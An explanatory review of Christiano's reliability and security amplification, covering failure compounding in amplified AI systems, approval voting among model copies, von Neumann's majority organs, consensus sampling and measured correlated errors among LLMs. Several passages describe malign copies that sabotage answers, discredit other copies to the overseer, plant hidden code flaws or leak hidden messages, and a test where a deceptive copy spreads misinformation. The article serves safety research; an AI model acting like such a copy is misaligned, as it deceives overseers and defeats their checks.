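# Reliability and Security Amplification: Keeping a Few Bad Steps from Corrupting an Amplified AI System

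## What an amplified system is and how one bad step can spoil it

Reliability amplification and security amplification are two proposed methods for keeping a composite AI system trustworthy when some of its parts go wrong. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), put both forward in October 2016. A composite system answers a hard question by having many copies of a weaker agent work on parts of it. The agent can be anything that takes in a question and returns an answer, such as a language model or a person with an hour to spend. Reliability amplification combines copies so that the group goes wrong by chance less often than a single copy would. Security amplification combines them to make it harder to find an input that corrupts the group than one that corrupts a single copy.

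### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means building a stronger, slower agent out of many calls to copies of a weaker one. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) gives the example of a question-answering system that cannot directly say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. Someone with access to the system asks it how to quantify solubility, then how much salt will dissolve in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano allowed the amplified version up to a day for work that the original agent does in a second.

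Suppose an engineer has a hundred-page design document and wants to know the largest risks in carrying it out. The overseer is the human or model whose judgement the system multiplies. It gives ten pages to each of ten copies, asks each copy for the risks in its pages, and combines the ten replies into one answer. The overseer doesn't have to read the document. If ten pages are still too many for one copy, each copy can split its pages among ten more copies, which makes a hundred calls in the bottom layer. Another layer would make a thousand.

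A tree like that soon takes too much computation to run for every question. Distillation avoids this by training one fast model to reproduce what the amplified system does. The builder runs the ten-copy system on many documents, records each question with its final answer, and trains a model on these pairs until it can answer in one call. That model then replaces the copies. Ten calls to it, with an overseer on top, make the next, stronger system, which the builder distils in turn. Iterated amplification alternates amplification and distillation in this way, starting each round from the last round's model.

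Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a working version in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In their notation, Amplify^H(X) is an overseer H who can consult copies of a model X. H poses a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of exchanges H writes a final answer, which X learns to predict from the original question alone. At the start X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X can learn only what H can answer unaided. Once X can give those easy answers, H can combine them into slightly better ones for X to learn. This process repeats, so X is always trained to match a system modestly smarter than itself. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The tree of subquestions existed only in training, though, and the model may solve problems in some quite different way.

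The trials used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. These problems have direct solutions, but the researchers pretended not to know them, as OpenAI put it when announcing the work. A hand-written program stood in for the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems.

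These results are encouraging about faults in one narrow respect. X's early answers were often useless, but training recovered anyway, so nonsense from the copies did no lasting harm. However, a hand-written overseer behaves consistently, and nobody tried to corrupt any part of the system, so the trials don't show what happens when one part works against the rest.

### Corrigibility, and two kinds of failure

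The loop is only worth running if some good property of the starting agent survives every round. For Christiano, that property is corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses the word broadly, to describe a system that honestly tries to help its users and to keep them able to correct it. Such a system helps users find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions, leaves them in effective control of their resources, and helps ensure that their AI systems go on doing all this. In AI safety the word often has a narrower meaning, such as not resisting an off-switch.

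Aiming for corrigibility leaves more room for error than aiming for the right values. Suppose an agent has a slightly distorted picture of what its overseer wants. If it simply pursues that picture, it will build successors with the same distortion or a worse one. A corrigible agent with the same picture still knows that the overseer would prefer the picture to improve, so it builds successors with a more accurate one. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small stumbles correct themselves, rather than along a balance beam. The same reasoning applies to amplification. A large compound agent's values may drift as it grows, but unless the drift is big enough to break corrigibility, the agent will keep trying to notice and manage it.

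If corrigibility really has a broad basin around it, each copy is either inside or outside, so the later arithmetic can treat failure as a yes-or-no event and count failures. If every copy were instead slightly off and the errors added up, there would be no clean failure rate. Christiano wrote his 2016 proposals in terms of "benign" agents, but by 2017 he thought he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along. He also called his account rambling and "not at all formal".

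Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Christiano credits with introducing the concept of corrigibility to AI, has doubted that it is so sturdy. A system might look corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it re-examines. That is a guess about how trained minds will work, and neither man had the evidence to settle it. Christiano did grant that a model that learns corrigibility from examples can fail at it, by chance or on odd inputs, as it can fail at anything else it learned. An amplified system therefore can't rely on corrigibility alone to prevent those failures.

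Copies can also fail in ways that have little to do with corrigibility. Christiano calls a failure benign when the system meets something it does not know how to handle and performs badly. He calls it malign when the system still behaves competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. In the engineer's document, a copy that overlooks a drainage problem on page 47 has failed benignly. A copy that sees the problem, leaves it out, and words its reply to make the overseer distrust the other nine copies has failed malignly. Christiano thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, but he has some hope of eliminating malign failures even then.

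Incompetence can have the same effect as malice. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches every possible strategy for the one that scores best on the prediction. A small, innocent error in the prediction leads the search to something the person does not want. Christiano hopes that aiming for corrigible behaviour instead of the best-scoring behaviour will keep incompetence and malice distinct, though he describes that hope as highly speculative.

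### How faults compound

Suppose a group has ten copies, each copy fails 1% of the time independently of the others, and one failure is enough to spoil the group's answer. The group succeeds only if all ten copies do, which happens with probability 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. So although the group is more capable than a single copy, it fails about 9.6% of the time, nearly ten times as often.

If the scheme is nested once more, so that each of the ten copies is itself a group of ten, a hundred calls must all go right, and the failure rate rises to about 63%. Another tenfold layer raises it above 99.9%. In general, if N calls must all go right and each fails with probability ε, the whole system fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is roughly Nε when Nε is small. Distilling the system into a new model doesn't lower the failure rate if the model copies the system faithfully, failures included.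 Ten calls to a model that fails 9.6% of the time give the same 63%.

Starting from a very reliable agent helps surprisingly little. Suppose the agent fails on one call in a million. Three layers make a thousand calls, so only about one run in a thousand fails. But the number of calls, N, grows tenfold with each layer, so the failure rate reaches 63% at six layers and nearly 100% at seven. Making the starting agent ten times more reliable allows only one more layer at the same failure rate.

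The assumption that one bad copy spoils everything is too harsh for benign failures. The overseer who never hears about the drainage problem still has nine good replies and an answer that is mostly right. The assumption is closer to the truth for malign failures, because a competent copy with a bad aim will write whatever reply does the most damage. Even then, an alert overseer should catch some of the bad replies. If the overseer at every level discards half of them and makes no mistakes of its own, the failure rates for the three layers drop from 9.6%, 63% and over 99.9% to about 4.9%, 22% and 69%. The rate still climbs, because each layer multiplies it by about five while it is small. With ten copies per layer, the overseer has to catch about nine in ten bad replies to stop the failure rate from growing.

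The distillation method also matters. A model that learns to imitate the amplified system picks up its failures along with its skills. Alternatively, the amplified system can only score the model's actions, from 0 to 1, while the model learns to earn high scores. An overseer that fails 1% of the time then moves the average score of any action by at most 0.01, so a terrible action still scores very low and the model should still avoid it. Christiano regarded this as a kind of reliability amplification that reinforcement learning (training by reward) provides automatically. It depends on the learner being precise enough, because a learner that keeps some small chance of a very bad action still has the compounding problem.

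### Chance failures and attacks

This arithmetic assumes chance failures, meaning bad behaviour that occurs at random, with a small probability that does not depend on the input. Christiano gave the example that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of people like him, most of whom are fine on any given day, could resist the occasional member who isn't, and might go wrong only one day in a billion.

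An attack is an input that reliably makes a copy behave badly, whether or not anyone designed it to. Christiano imagined a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies see the same argument, all ten become saboteurs. Adding copies doesn't help because they all have the same weakness.

The design document shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose tests on many documents find that a copy fails 1% of the time. Every document might carry a 1% risk on each reading, or 99% of documents might be safe while the other 1% contain a paragraph that corrupts any copy that reads it. The average failure rate is the same either way. If failures are random, a second reading by a fresh copy will almost always succeed. If a bad paragraph causes them, every rereading of that document will fail too. And if the paragraph is on page 47, corrupting the one copy that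 reads page 47 is enough to corrupt the whole answer.

The builder can guard against chance failures by giving the same work to several copies and letting them vote. Stopping attacks requires changing what the copies see, for instance by splitting the input into pieces so small that no copy reads enough to be corrupted. Reliability can be measured by the failure rate, but a better measure of security is how hard it is to find a bad input, because a system is safe in practice if its few bad inputs would take centuries to discover. Training also passes on vulnerabilities, which makes them hard to remove. A model that learned to imitate people competently will fall for the arguments that people fall for, and so will the model distilled from ten copies of it.

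Christiano's model of chance failure assumes only that the builder gets an aligned agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. Such failures are possible because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can treat the same page differently. One reader on the forum where Christiano republished these ideas found chance failure the odder of the two kinds of failure, because the reader expected an agent to turn incorrigible in response to something, not suddenly and at random whatever the input. The reader also argued that if the scheme starts from an agent that sees only inputs small enough to keep it corrigible, reliability amplification should have no failures left to remove. The objection has some merit, since a builder who could guarantee good behaviour on every input would not need voting.

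### The history of the two ideas

Christiano published his proposal on reliability amplification on 20 October 2016 and the one on security amplification six days later. In 2018 he wrote another essay on security, about whether enough overseers, each restricted to very simple questions, could together work out anything. That autumn he began gathering his posts into a sequence, *Iterated Amplification* (2018), on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The two 2016 proposals reappeared there in early 2019. By then he had noted in the security proposal that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that his particular scheme, in which each copy handles only small pieces of the input, could not work on its own.

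After that, people mostly stopped discussing the subject. Some years later, a forum reader who had found only one passing mention of security amplification in three years asked why. The reader wondered whether people thought the problem was unimportant or too hard, or whether there were too few researchers. Another participant compared the approach to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents and saw no reason why such a bureaucracy would behave well. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), where IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Steven Byrnes called the whole line of research a dead end. He expects that systems trained this way would never become powerful enough to matter much. A commenter replied that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem in mathematics, and suspected that the usual case against such training proves too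 much.

Byrnes objects to the training method, but the arithmetic applies to any system that hands parts of a job to many copies of a model, however its builders trained the model. The practical question for anyone who builds or assesses such a system is whether a few corrupted steps can still make the whole system incorrigible after its builders add copies, check steps and cut down the inputs.

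## Using redundant copies against chance failures

The usual way to get reliable results from unreliable parts is to run several and take the majority answer. Reliability amplification applies this idea to agents.

Christiano stated the goal in terms of policies, which are complete rules for what an agent does on any input. A policy counts as benign only if it behaves well on every input. A builder who trains or samples an agent doesn't know which policy will result, so the builder has a probability distribution over policies. That distribution is ε-close to a benign policy if some distribution over benign policies lies within a total variation distance of ε from it. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At ε = 1%, no outcome is more than one percentage point likelier than under that benign distribution. This corresponds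 to Christiano's model of chance failure, in which the builder draws an adversarial agent with probability ε. Reliability amplification should turn an ε-close distribution into a δ-close one of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε.

### The three-way vote

For a single decision, Christiano proposed this procedure:

1. Draw three agents from the distribution.
2. Give them the same question and let them discuss it for a while.
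3. Ask each agent to propose one action.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
5. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Suppose the engineer with the hundred-page document asks what to change first. One aligned copy suggests rerouting a drain and another suggests thickening a wall, both sensible ideas. An adversarial copy suggests removing an overflow valve. If each copy had one vote and backed its own idea, the three proposals would tie, and a random tie-break would choose removing the valve one time in three. With approval voting, the aligned copies can each approve both the drain and the wall, so those proposals get two votes each and removing the valve gets one.

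If ε = 1% and the draws are independent, all three copies are aligned 97.03% of the time, and the group then does something good. Two or more copies are adversarial about 0.03% of the time, or roughly 3ε², and Christiano treated those cases as failures. In the remaining 2.94% of draws, exactly one copy is adversarial. If the group chose a proposal at random whenever it disagreed, the overall chance of a bad action would be 1%, the same as for a single copy. If the aligned copies always reject the bad proposal, the failure rate falls to 0.03%.

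Real copies will probably fall somewhere in between. If the bad proposal still wins one time in ten against two aligned copies, the group fails about 0.32% of the time, roughly a third of a single copy's rate. Christiano hoped that aligned copies could do at least somewhat better than chance at recognising each other or good actions. Any real advantage over chance lowers the failure rate, and the builder can then hold votes among these groups of three to lower it further.

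### Whether the loop gains

Each round of amplification raises the failure rate, so voting has to lower it by more than amplification raises it. Suppose the system that makes ten calls, all of which must go right, replaces each call with an ideal three-way vote. If each copy fails with probability ε, one vote fails with probability about 3ε², and at least one of the ten votes fails with probability about 30ε². That is smaller than ε only if ε starts below about 1/30, or 3.3%. Starting from 1%, the failure rate falls to 0.3% after one round and about 0.03% after two. Starting from 5%, it rises to 7.5% after one round and keeps rising with every further round.

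An imperfect vote does much more damage in the loop. The vote that loses one time in ten to a lone adversary cuts the failure rate to about three tenths, but the ten calls then multiply it by ten, so the rate triples each round even if it starts out tiny. Two nested votes, using nine copies per call, would bring that factor down only to 0.9, so failures would barely decline. For a single vote to keep the failure rate from growing, the aligned copies would have to beat a lone adversary at least 29 times in 30.

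Voting also costs capability, and Christiano expressed the trade-off as an inequality. Suppose a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. A builder who runs x rounds of capability amplification and y rounds of voting ends up more capable if xΔ′ > yΔ, and more reliable if y log R > x log R′. Some mix of x and y satisfies both conditions exactly when

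Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Capability amplification has to gain more capability per unit of reliability lost than voting loses per unit restored. With the ten-call system and the imperfect vote, R′ is 10 and R is about 3.3, so a round of amplification must add more than 1.9 times the capability that one vote loses.

An ideal vote meets the condition once ε is small enough, because its R grows as ε shrinks. It divides a failure rate of 1% by about 33 and a failure rate of 0.1% by about 333. However much each vote reduces capability, some fixed number of amplification rounds will restore it. Those rounds multiply the failure rate by a fixed factor, which R exceeds when ε is small enough. But Christiano thought it more likely that aligned copies would judge imperfectly, which would keep R roughly constant. He considered the condition quite plausible in that case, though far from certain.

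The loop also cannot drive failures to zero, because the human and the training method both make mistakes. Suppose each distillation adds e to the failure rate, so that each round changes it from ε to 30ε² + e. If e is 0.1%, the failure rate settles just above 0.1%. If e is more than 1/120, or about 0.83%, the failure rate grows every round, even if the starting agent was perfect.

### Von Neumann's reliable machines

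The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, found the same kind of cliff in computing hardware, in lectures that reached print in 1956. His basic part, the majority organ, has three input lines and puts out whatever value at least two of them carry. It also malfunctions on its own with probability ε. If each input line is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

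ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The 3η² term is the same as in the three-way vote, and the rest comes mostly from the voter's own errors. If a machine votes repeatedly on the same signal, the error rate settles at about ε + 3ε² as long as ε is below 1/6. Parts that fail 8% of the time can therefore hold a signal at roughly 10% error indefinitely. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts to one half, and the output no longer depends on the input.

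Signals are harder to protect during computation than in storage. A part that combines three different signals can't outvote an error in one of them, so the errors on its inputs add up. Von Neumann's first design therefore made three copies of everything before each such step and voted on the results. It works only if each part fails less than 0.73% of the time, and it triples the size of the machine for every extra step in the longest chain of operations. At 160 steps, which he did not consider excessive, the machine needs about 2 × 10^76 parts, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

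Von Neumann's other design, multiplexing, needs fewer parts. It sends each signal along a bundle of N lines. If at least 93% of the lines fire, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% fire, it means no. Anything in between is a malfunction. Parts called executive organs do the computing, and errors build up as they work. Restoring organs then take majority votes among the lines, which pushes the bundle back towards all lines firing or none. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, a bundle of 5,000 a few times in a million, and a bundle of 20,000 less than once in 10^18. If the parts fail more than about 1.07% of the time, no bundle is big enough to make the system reliable.

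Majority votes among more copies can tolerate less reliable parts, but only up to a threshold. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to majorities of any size and proves that they all have such a threshold. A five-way vote tolerates parts that err up to about 23% of the time, compared with about 17% for a three-way vote. The paper also reworks a theorem by Evans and Schulman that applies however the parts are connected. If three-input parts err more than about 21% of the time, a circuit that depends on many inputs gives an answer little better than a coin toss.

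Capability amplification and voting have roles similar to those of von Neumann's executive and restoring organs: the first does the computation, and the second reduces the errors. An AI builder avoids the rapid growth in components that von Neumann's construction requires, because distillation turns each round's tree of calls back into a single model. However, distillation introduces its own errors at every round.

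### Why agents are harder to outvote

Von Neumann's lines carry only a yes or a no, so all the correct lines agree, whereas agents can give many different correct answers. Christiano gave the example of 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. Three copies will usually give three different answers, and the bad one looks like any other answer that only one copy proposed. If the copies can't recognise one another's good answers, adding more copies never gets the failure rate below 1%.

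The mathematics of voting has the same gap. According to *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), if n independent voters choose among M answers, the most popular answer is correct with probability at least 1 − (M − 1)e^(−nθ²/2), where θ is the average margin by which the correct answer leads each rival. In Christiano's example no answer leads any other, so θ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, however many voters there are.

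The copies therefore have to judge proposals as well as count votes. Aksu showed that if a checker accepts good answers with probability β and bad ones with probability α, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is good by β/α. Acceptance by a copy that accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones raises odds of 99 to 1 to 891 to 1, which cuts the failure rate from 1% to about 0.11%. This holds only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the proposer's, which is doubtful when both are copies of one model.

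In a long task, a first step may make sense only as part of a plan that one copy has worked out privately. Three aligned copies can each have a different plan, and once the group takes the first step of one plan, it depends on the copy that devised it. If that copy later fails, the other two don't know how to continue. Christiano's answer was that the copies must be able to write down a shared plan that works as well as any private one, so that any of them can continue. It would also be enough for any two copies to share a plan, if the third could arbitrate when they later disagreed.

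Unlike a broken wire, an adversarial copy can choose where to do its damage. In the engineer's vote, the drain and the wall tied at two approvals each, and the adversarial copy can settle the tie by approving whichever does more harm. An adversary is present in about 3ε of all votes, so this isn't rare. If the copies are equally able, the aligned ones can compensate by favouring the better of the two good proposals, but not for harms that only the adversary foresees. In Christiano's extreme case, two friendly humans would probably lose a discussion with a malicious superintelligence. The scheme therefore suits copies of one model better than a panel of strong and weak models, even though a mixed panel is less likely to share the same faults.

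Redundant hardware costs more money, but each part works as well as before. Copies of an AI that debate and criticise have less time to think about the question, and Christiano wasn't sure the group could make up the loss.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, gave three copies of a language model different expert roles, let them discuss exam-style questions and compared seven ways of reaching a decision. Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases, because the copies tended to approve everything. Christiano's procedure would break such ties at random, so in a group with one adversary the vote would gain nothing. The models were small ones from the Llama 3 family, and approving a wrong exam answer did no harm. Still, a builder should measure how often copies withhold approval before relying on them to do it.

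Discussion between copies also has mixed effects. Kaesberg and colleagues found that adding rounds of discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy, while having each copy draft an answer before seeing the others raised it by up to 3.3%. In *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison on legal reasoning, small models did better when they reasoned separately and voted at the end, because in discussion they tended to adopt the dominant argument even when it was badly wrong. Models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better by negotiating a consensus, so some of this problem may go away as models improve.

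A copy that deliberately misleads the others is more dangerous than one that is merely mistaken. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports a test in which copies of GPT-4.1 discussed news stories. One copy received misinformation and an opposing view to argue for, while the others each received a true but partial account. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, and 37.4% of the honest copies repeated it in their own conclusions. After three rounds, the groups had kept 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 46.5% without the misleading copy. Yet GPT-4.1 identified every piece of misinformation when given the full article.

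Repeating a false claim is different from choosing a bad action, but if a lone adversary won 59% of three-way votes, voting would be worse than picking a proposal at random. Giving every copy the full evidence should help a good deal, but it conflicts with the usual protection from attacks, which is to show each copy as little as possible.

### Consensus sampling

A newer method drops the discussion and compares probabilities instead. A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, which a builder with access to the model can find by multiplying the probabilities of successive words. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody needs to know which ones. Each round of their algorithm picks one of the models at random, draws a candidate answer from it and looks up the probability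 that each of the k models gives to that candidate. The algorithm then accepts the candidate with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k probabilities).

If R rounds pass without an acceptance, the algorithm abstains and returns no answer. (R here is a number of rounds, not Christiano's reliability factor.)

Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three give a candidate a probability of 1%, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always accepts it. If the bad model instead plants a hidden flaw in some code, it might give that exact code a probability of 50% while the safe models give it one in a million. The ratio is then about six in a million, so the algorithm almost never accepts the code. The algorithm can reject the code without anyone finding the flaw, which matters because cryptographers have shown that some planted flaws and hidden messages are practically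 impossible to detect by inspection.

By the main theorem, the chance that the algorithm returns an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any set of unsafe answers, including sets that nobody has thought to define. The proof first bounds the risk in one round. The chance of drawing a particular answer is the average of the probabilities that the k models give it, and multiplying this by the acceptance ratio leaves the average of the s smallest. That can't be more than the average over the s safest models, whatever the other models do. Adding up over all unsafe answers gives the bound for one round, and R rounds multiply it by at most R. If two models each have a one-in-a-million risk and R is 10, the result has a risk of at most one in 100,000.

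The theorem doesn't require independent failures, but it does need models that agree enough to produce an answer. Kalai and colleagues define the overlap of the safe models by taking the smallest probability that any of them gives each answer and summing these over all answers. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the probability that the algorithm abstains is at most 0.9^R after R rounds, which is about 35% for 10 rounds and just under 1% for 44. But running 44 rounds also multiplies the risk bound by 44. This hardly matters for a one-in-a-million risk, but for models that are unsafe 1% of the time the bound becomes 44%, which is useless. The safe models must also be a majority, because otherwise the bad ones can force the algorithm to abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the safe models would say.

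Consensus sampling handles one version of Christiano's example with 99 good answers well. Suppose two aligned models each spread their probability evenly over the 99 good answers, and an adversarial model always gives the bad one. The aligned models will rarely choose the same answer, but they assign each answer the same probability. In each round, the algorithm returns a good answer half the time and never returns the bad one, so after seven rounds it abstains less than 1% of the time. If all three are instead the same model, which spreads its probability evenly over all 100 answers, the algorithm always accepts the first draw because the ratio is always 1, and the failure rate is still 1%.

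The method protects against a bad model in the group but not against rare bad outputs from a model that is otherwise fine. In Christiano's lottery, a builder would draw three separately trained models, each adversarial with probability ε. The chance that fewer than two are aligned is about 3ε². When at least two are aligned, the risk is at most R times the aligned models' risk, r. The total risk is at most about 3ε² + Rr. This is nearly as good as the ideal vote, and it doesn't require the copies to recognise sabotage.

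It also limits how much an adversary can influence which good answer is chosen. Kalai and colleagues proved that the unsafe models have no more influence than someone who sees R answers drawn from the safe models and either picks one or forces an abstention. That influence is at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or three bits when R is 7. But the limit applies to each question separately, so a system that makes a thousand calls could leak up to 3,000 bits, enough for a hidden message of a few hundred characters.

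The researchers tested consensus sampling on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts, and the share of prompts on which it abstained fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the bad source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it conspicuous. With only 30 prompts, the true unsafe rate could also be as high as 12%.

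The method depends on overlap between the models' output distributions. Two harmless language models may barely overlap on a long text because there are so many ways to word it, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. The algorithm would then nearly always abstain. It would also reject an excellent answer that only one model would ever give, since that model might be the bad one. The method is more promising for short answers, which the copies in an amplified system often give to narrow subquestions.

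Requiring models to agree already works well for some kinds of short answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports results for a panel of four models from different families that answers only when all four agree. On 500 mathematics problems, the panel answered 85% of the questions and got 99.5% of those right, compared with 95.6% when it had to answer every question. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, accuracy rose from 70% to 100%, but the panel answered only a third of them. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, unanimous answers were still wrong 23% of the time because the models shared mistakes.

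Abstaining is safer than returning a bad answer, but abstentions also accumulate. If each call abstains 1% of the time, a system that makes a thousand calls will almost certainly hit an abstention somewhere, and every retry adds to the risk. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that always answers. After R rejections, it chooses among the rejected candidates, favouring those with the most support from the models that give them the highest probabilities. Its risk bound adds a term to the original, (1 − Z)^R × ρ, where Z measures the models' agreement and ρ is the chance that the fallback choice is unsafe. The proof treats this term as negligible by letting R grow large, but the final bound also limits R to the number of models. With ten models and Z = 0.01, the algorithm reaches the fallback about 90% of the time, so the risk is mostly ρ, which the theorem does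 not usefully limit.

### Failures that depend on the input

Most calculations about voting assume that each failure is random and unrelated to the question. The forum reader found this assumption odd, and von Neumann called a constant failure rate unrealistic. A part might fail more often on some inputs than on others, as it ages, or because it differs from its neighbours. Von Neumann left this more realistic case unsolved.

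The benefit of voting depends heavily on how failures are spread across questions. Suppose copies fail 1% of the time on average, and the aligned ones always recognise a bad proposal. If the 1% risk is the same on every question, a three-way vote fails 0.03% of the time. If the failures fall on a tenth of the questions, with a 10% risk on each of those, the vote fails 0.28% of the time. If they fall on one question in a hundred and a copy always fails there, the vote fails 1% of the time, no better than a single copy. On questions where a copy fails more than half the time but not always, voting makes failure more likely.

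In Christiano's definition, chance determines which policy the builder draws, and an adversarial policy may behave perfectly until one particular question arrives. Voting therefore requires only that separately drawn policies not turn bad on the same question. Separately trained models with different hidden triggers meet that condition, but three calls to a single model with a trigger don't. Voting is still useful however safe the starting agent is, because distillation adds errors of its own.

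Consensus sampling likewise protects against failures in a few models but not against failures that too many of them share. Its bound applies to each prompt separately, so different models can be unsafe on different prompts, as long as enough models are safe on each one. To defeat it with a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted during training), an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, are a worse problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks work on many models regardless of who trained them, and the method won't help against those until the models themselves are harder to fool.

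## Testing whether the copies fail independently

A builder can measure how often copies fail on the same input, and the measurements so far suggest that it happens a lot.

### What shared failures do to a vote

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates exact error rates for a small example in which nine copies vote on a yes-or-no question. If each copy errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 1.96% of the time. If something misleads all the copies in 10% of cases, such as a faulty document they have all read, and each copy then errs 80% of the time, the majority is wrong 11.57% of the time. Adding voters would lower this only to about 10%, because a very large panel would be right in nearly every ordinary case and wrong in nearly every misleading one.

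If copies enter a shared failure state with probability q, and most of them err in that state, a large vote has an error rate of about q. More exactly, Aksu proved that as the panel grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances push each copy's accuracy below one half. If circumstances make a question harder but still leave each copy right more often than not, the builder only needs more votes.

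A related measure uses the correlation γ between two copies' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the copies always err together. The share of copies that vote correctly then varies as much as it would with

n/(1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. With γ = 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 voters and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of copies is worth more than 1/γ, which is five. This effective number is a warning about redundancy and doesn't give the failure rate. Suppose copies err 10% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Then γ is 0.0625 and the limit is 16 voters, yet a big enough vote still gets every question right, because copies are usually right on all of them.

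Shared failures also make agreement less reassuring. In Krishnamaneni's example, unanimous votes are wrong 10% of the time when each copy errs in 80% of the misleading cases, and 24% of the time when each copy errs in 90% of them. If a builder can check only about a quarter of the votes, using a verifier that errs 2% of the time, checking the unanimous votes first lowers the overall error rate to 6.73%. Checking votes at random gives 9.41%, and checking the close votes first, the natural choice, gives 9.98%. The verifier helps only if it doesn't share the copies' weakness. In the 80% case, a verifier that always errs when the copies are misled leaves the error rate at 11.80% even if it checks every vote, slightly worse than no checking.

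### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. On the second it happened 42% of the time, against 13%.

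Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other, and sharing a base architecture added about 8 points. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing models from different vendors doesn't guarantee independent errors, since two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

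In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, while a simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes scored about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct.

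Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models of similar ability gave more similar answers than models from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

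The vote did beat the average member, which scored about 0.75, but it lost to the best member, partly because ten weaker models could outvote five stronger ones. Manrique and colleagues point out that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and conclude that the models had knowledge the vote couldn't recover. But 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

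### Copies of one model

An amplified system usually calls copies of a single model, whose errors overlap even more than those of different models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They assumed that each verdict depends on whether a hidden score crosses a threshold, and estimated the correlation ρ between the scores. For open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. For repeated samples from one model, the median ρ was 1.00, and a three-way vote among such samples hardly reduced the losses from wrong verdicts.

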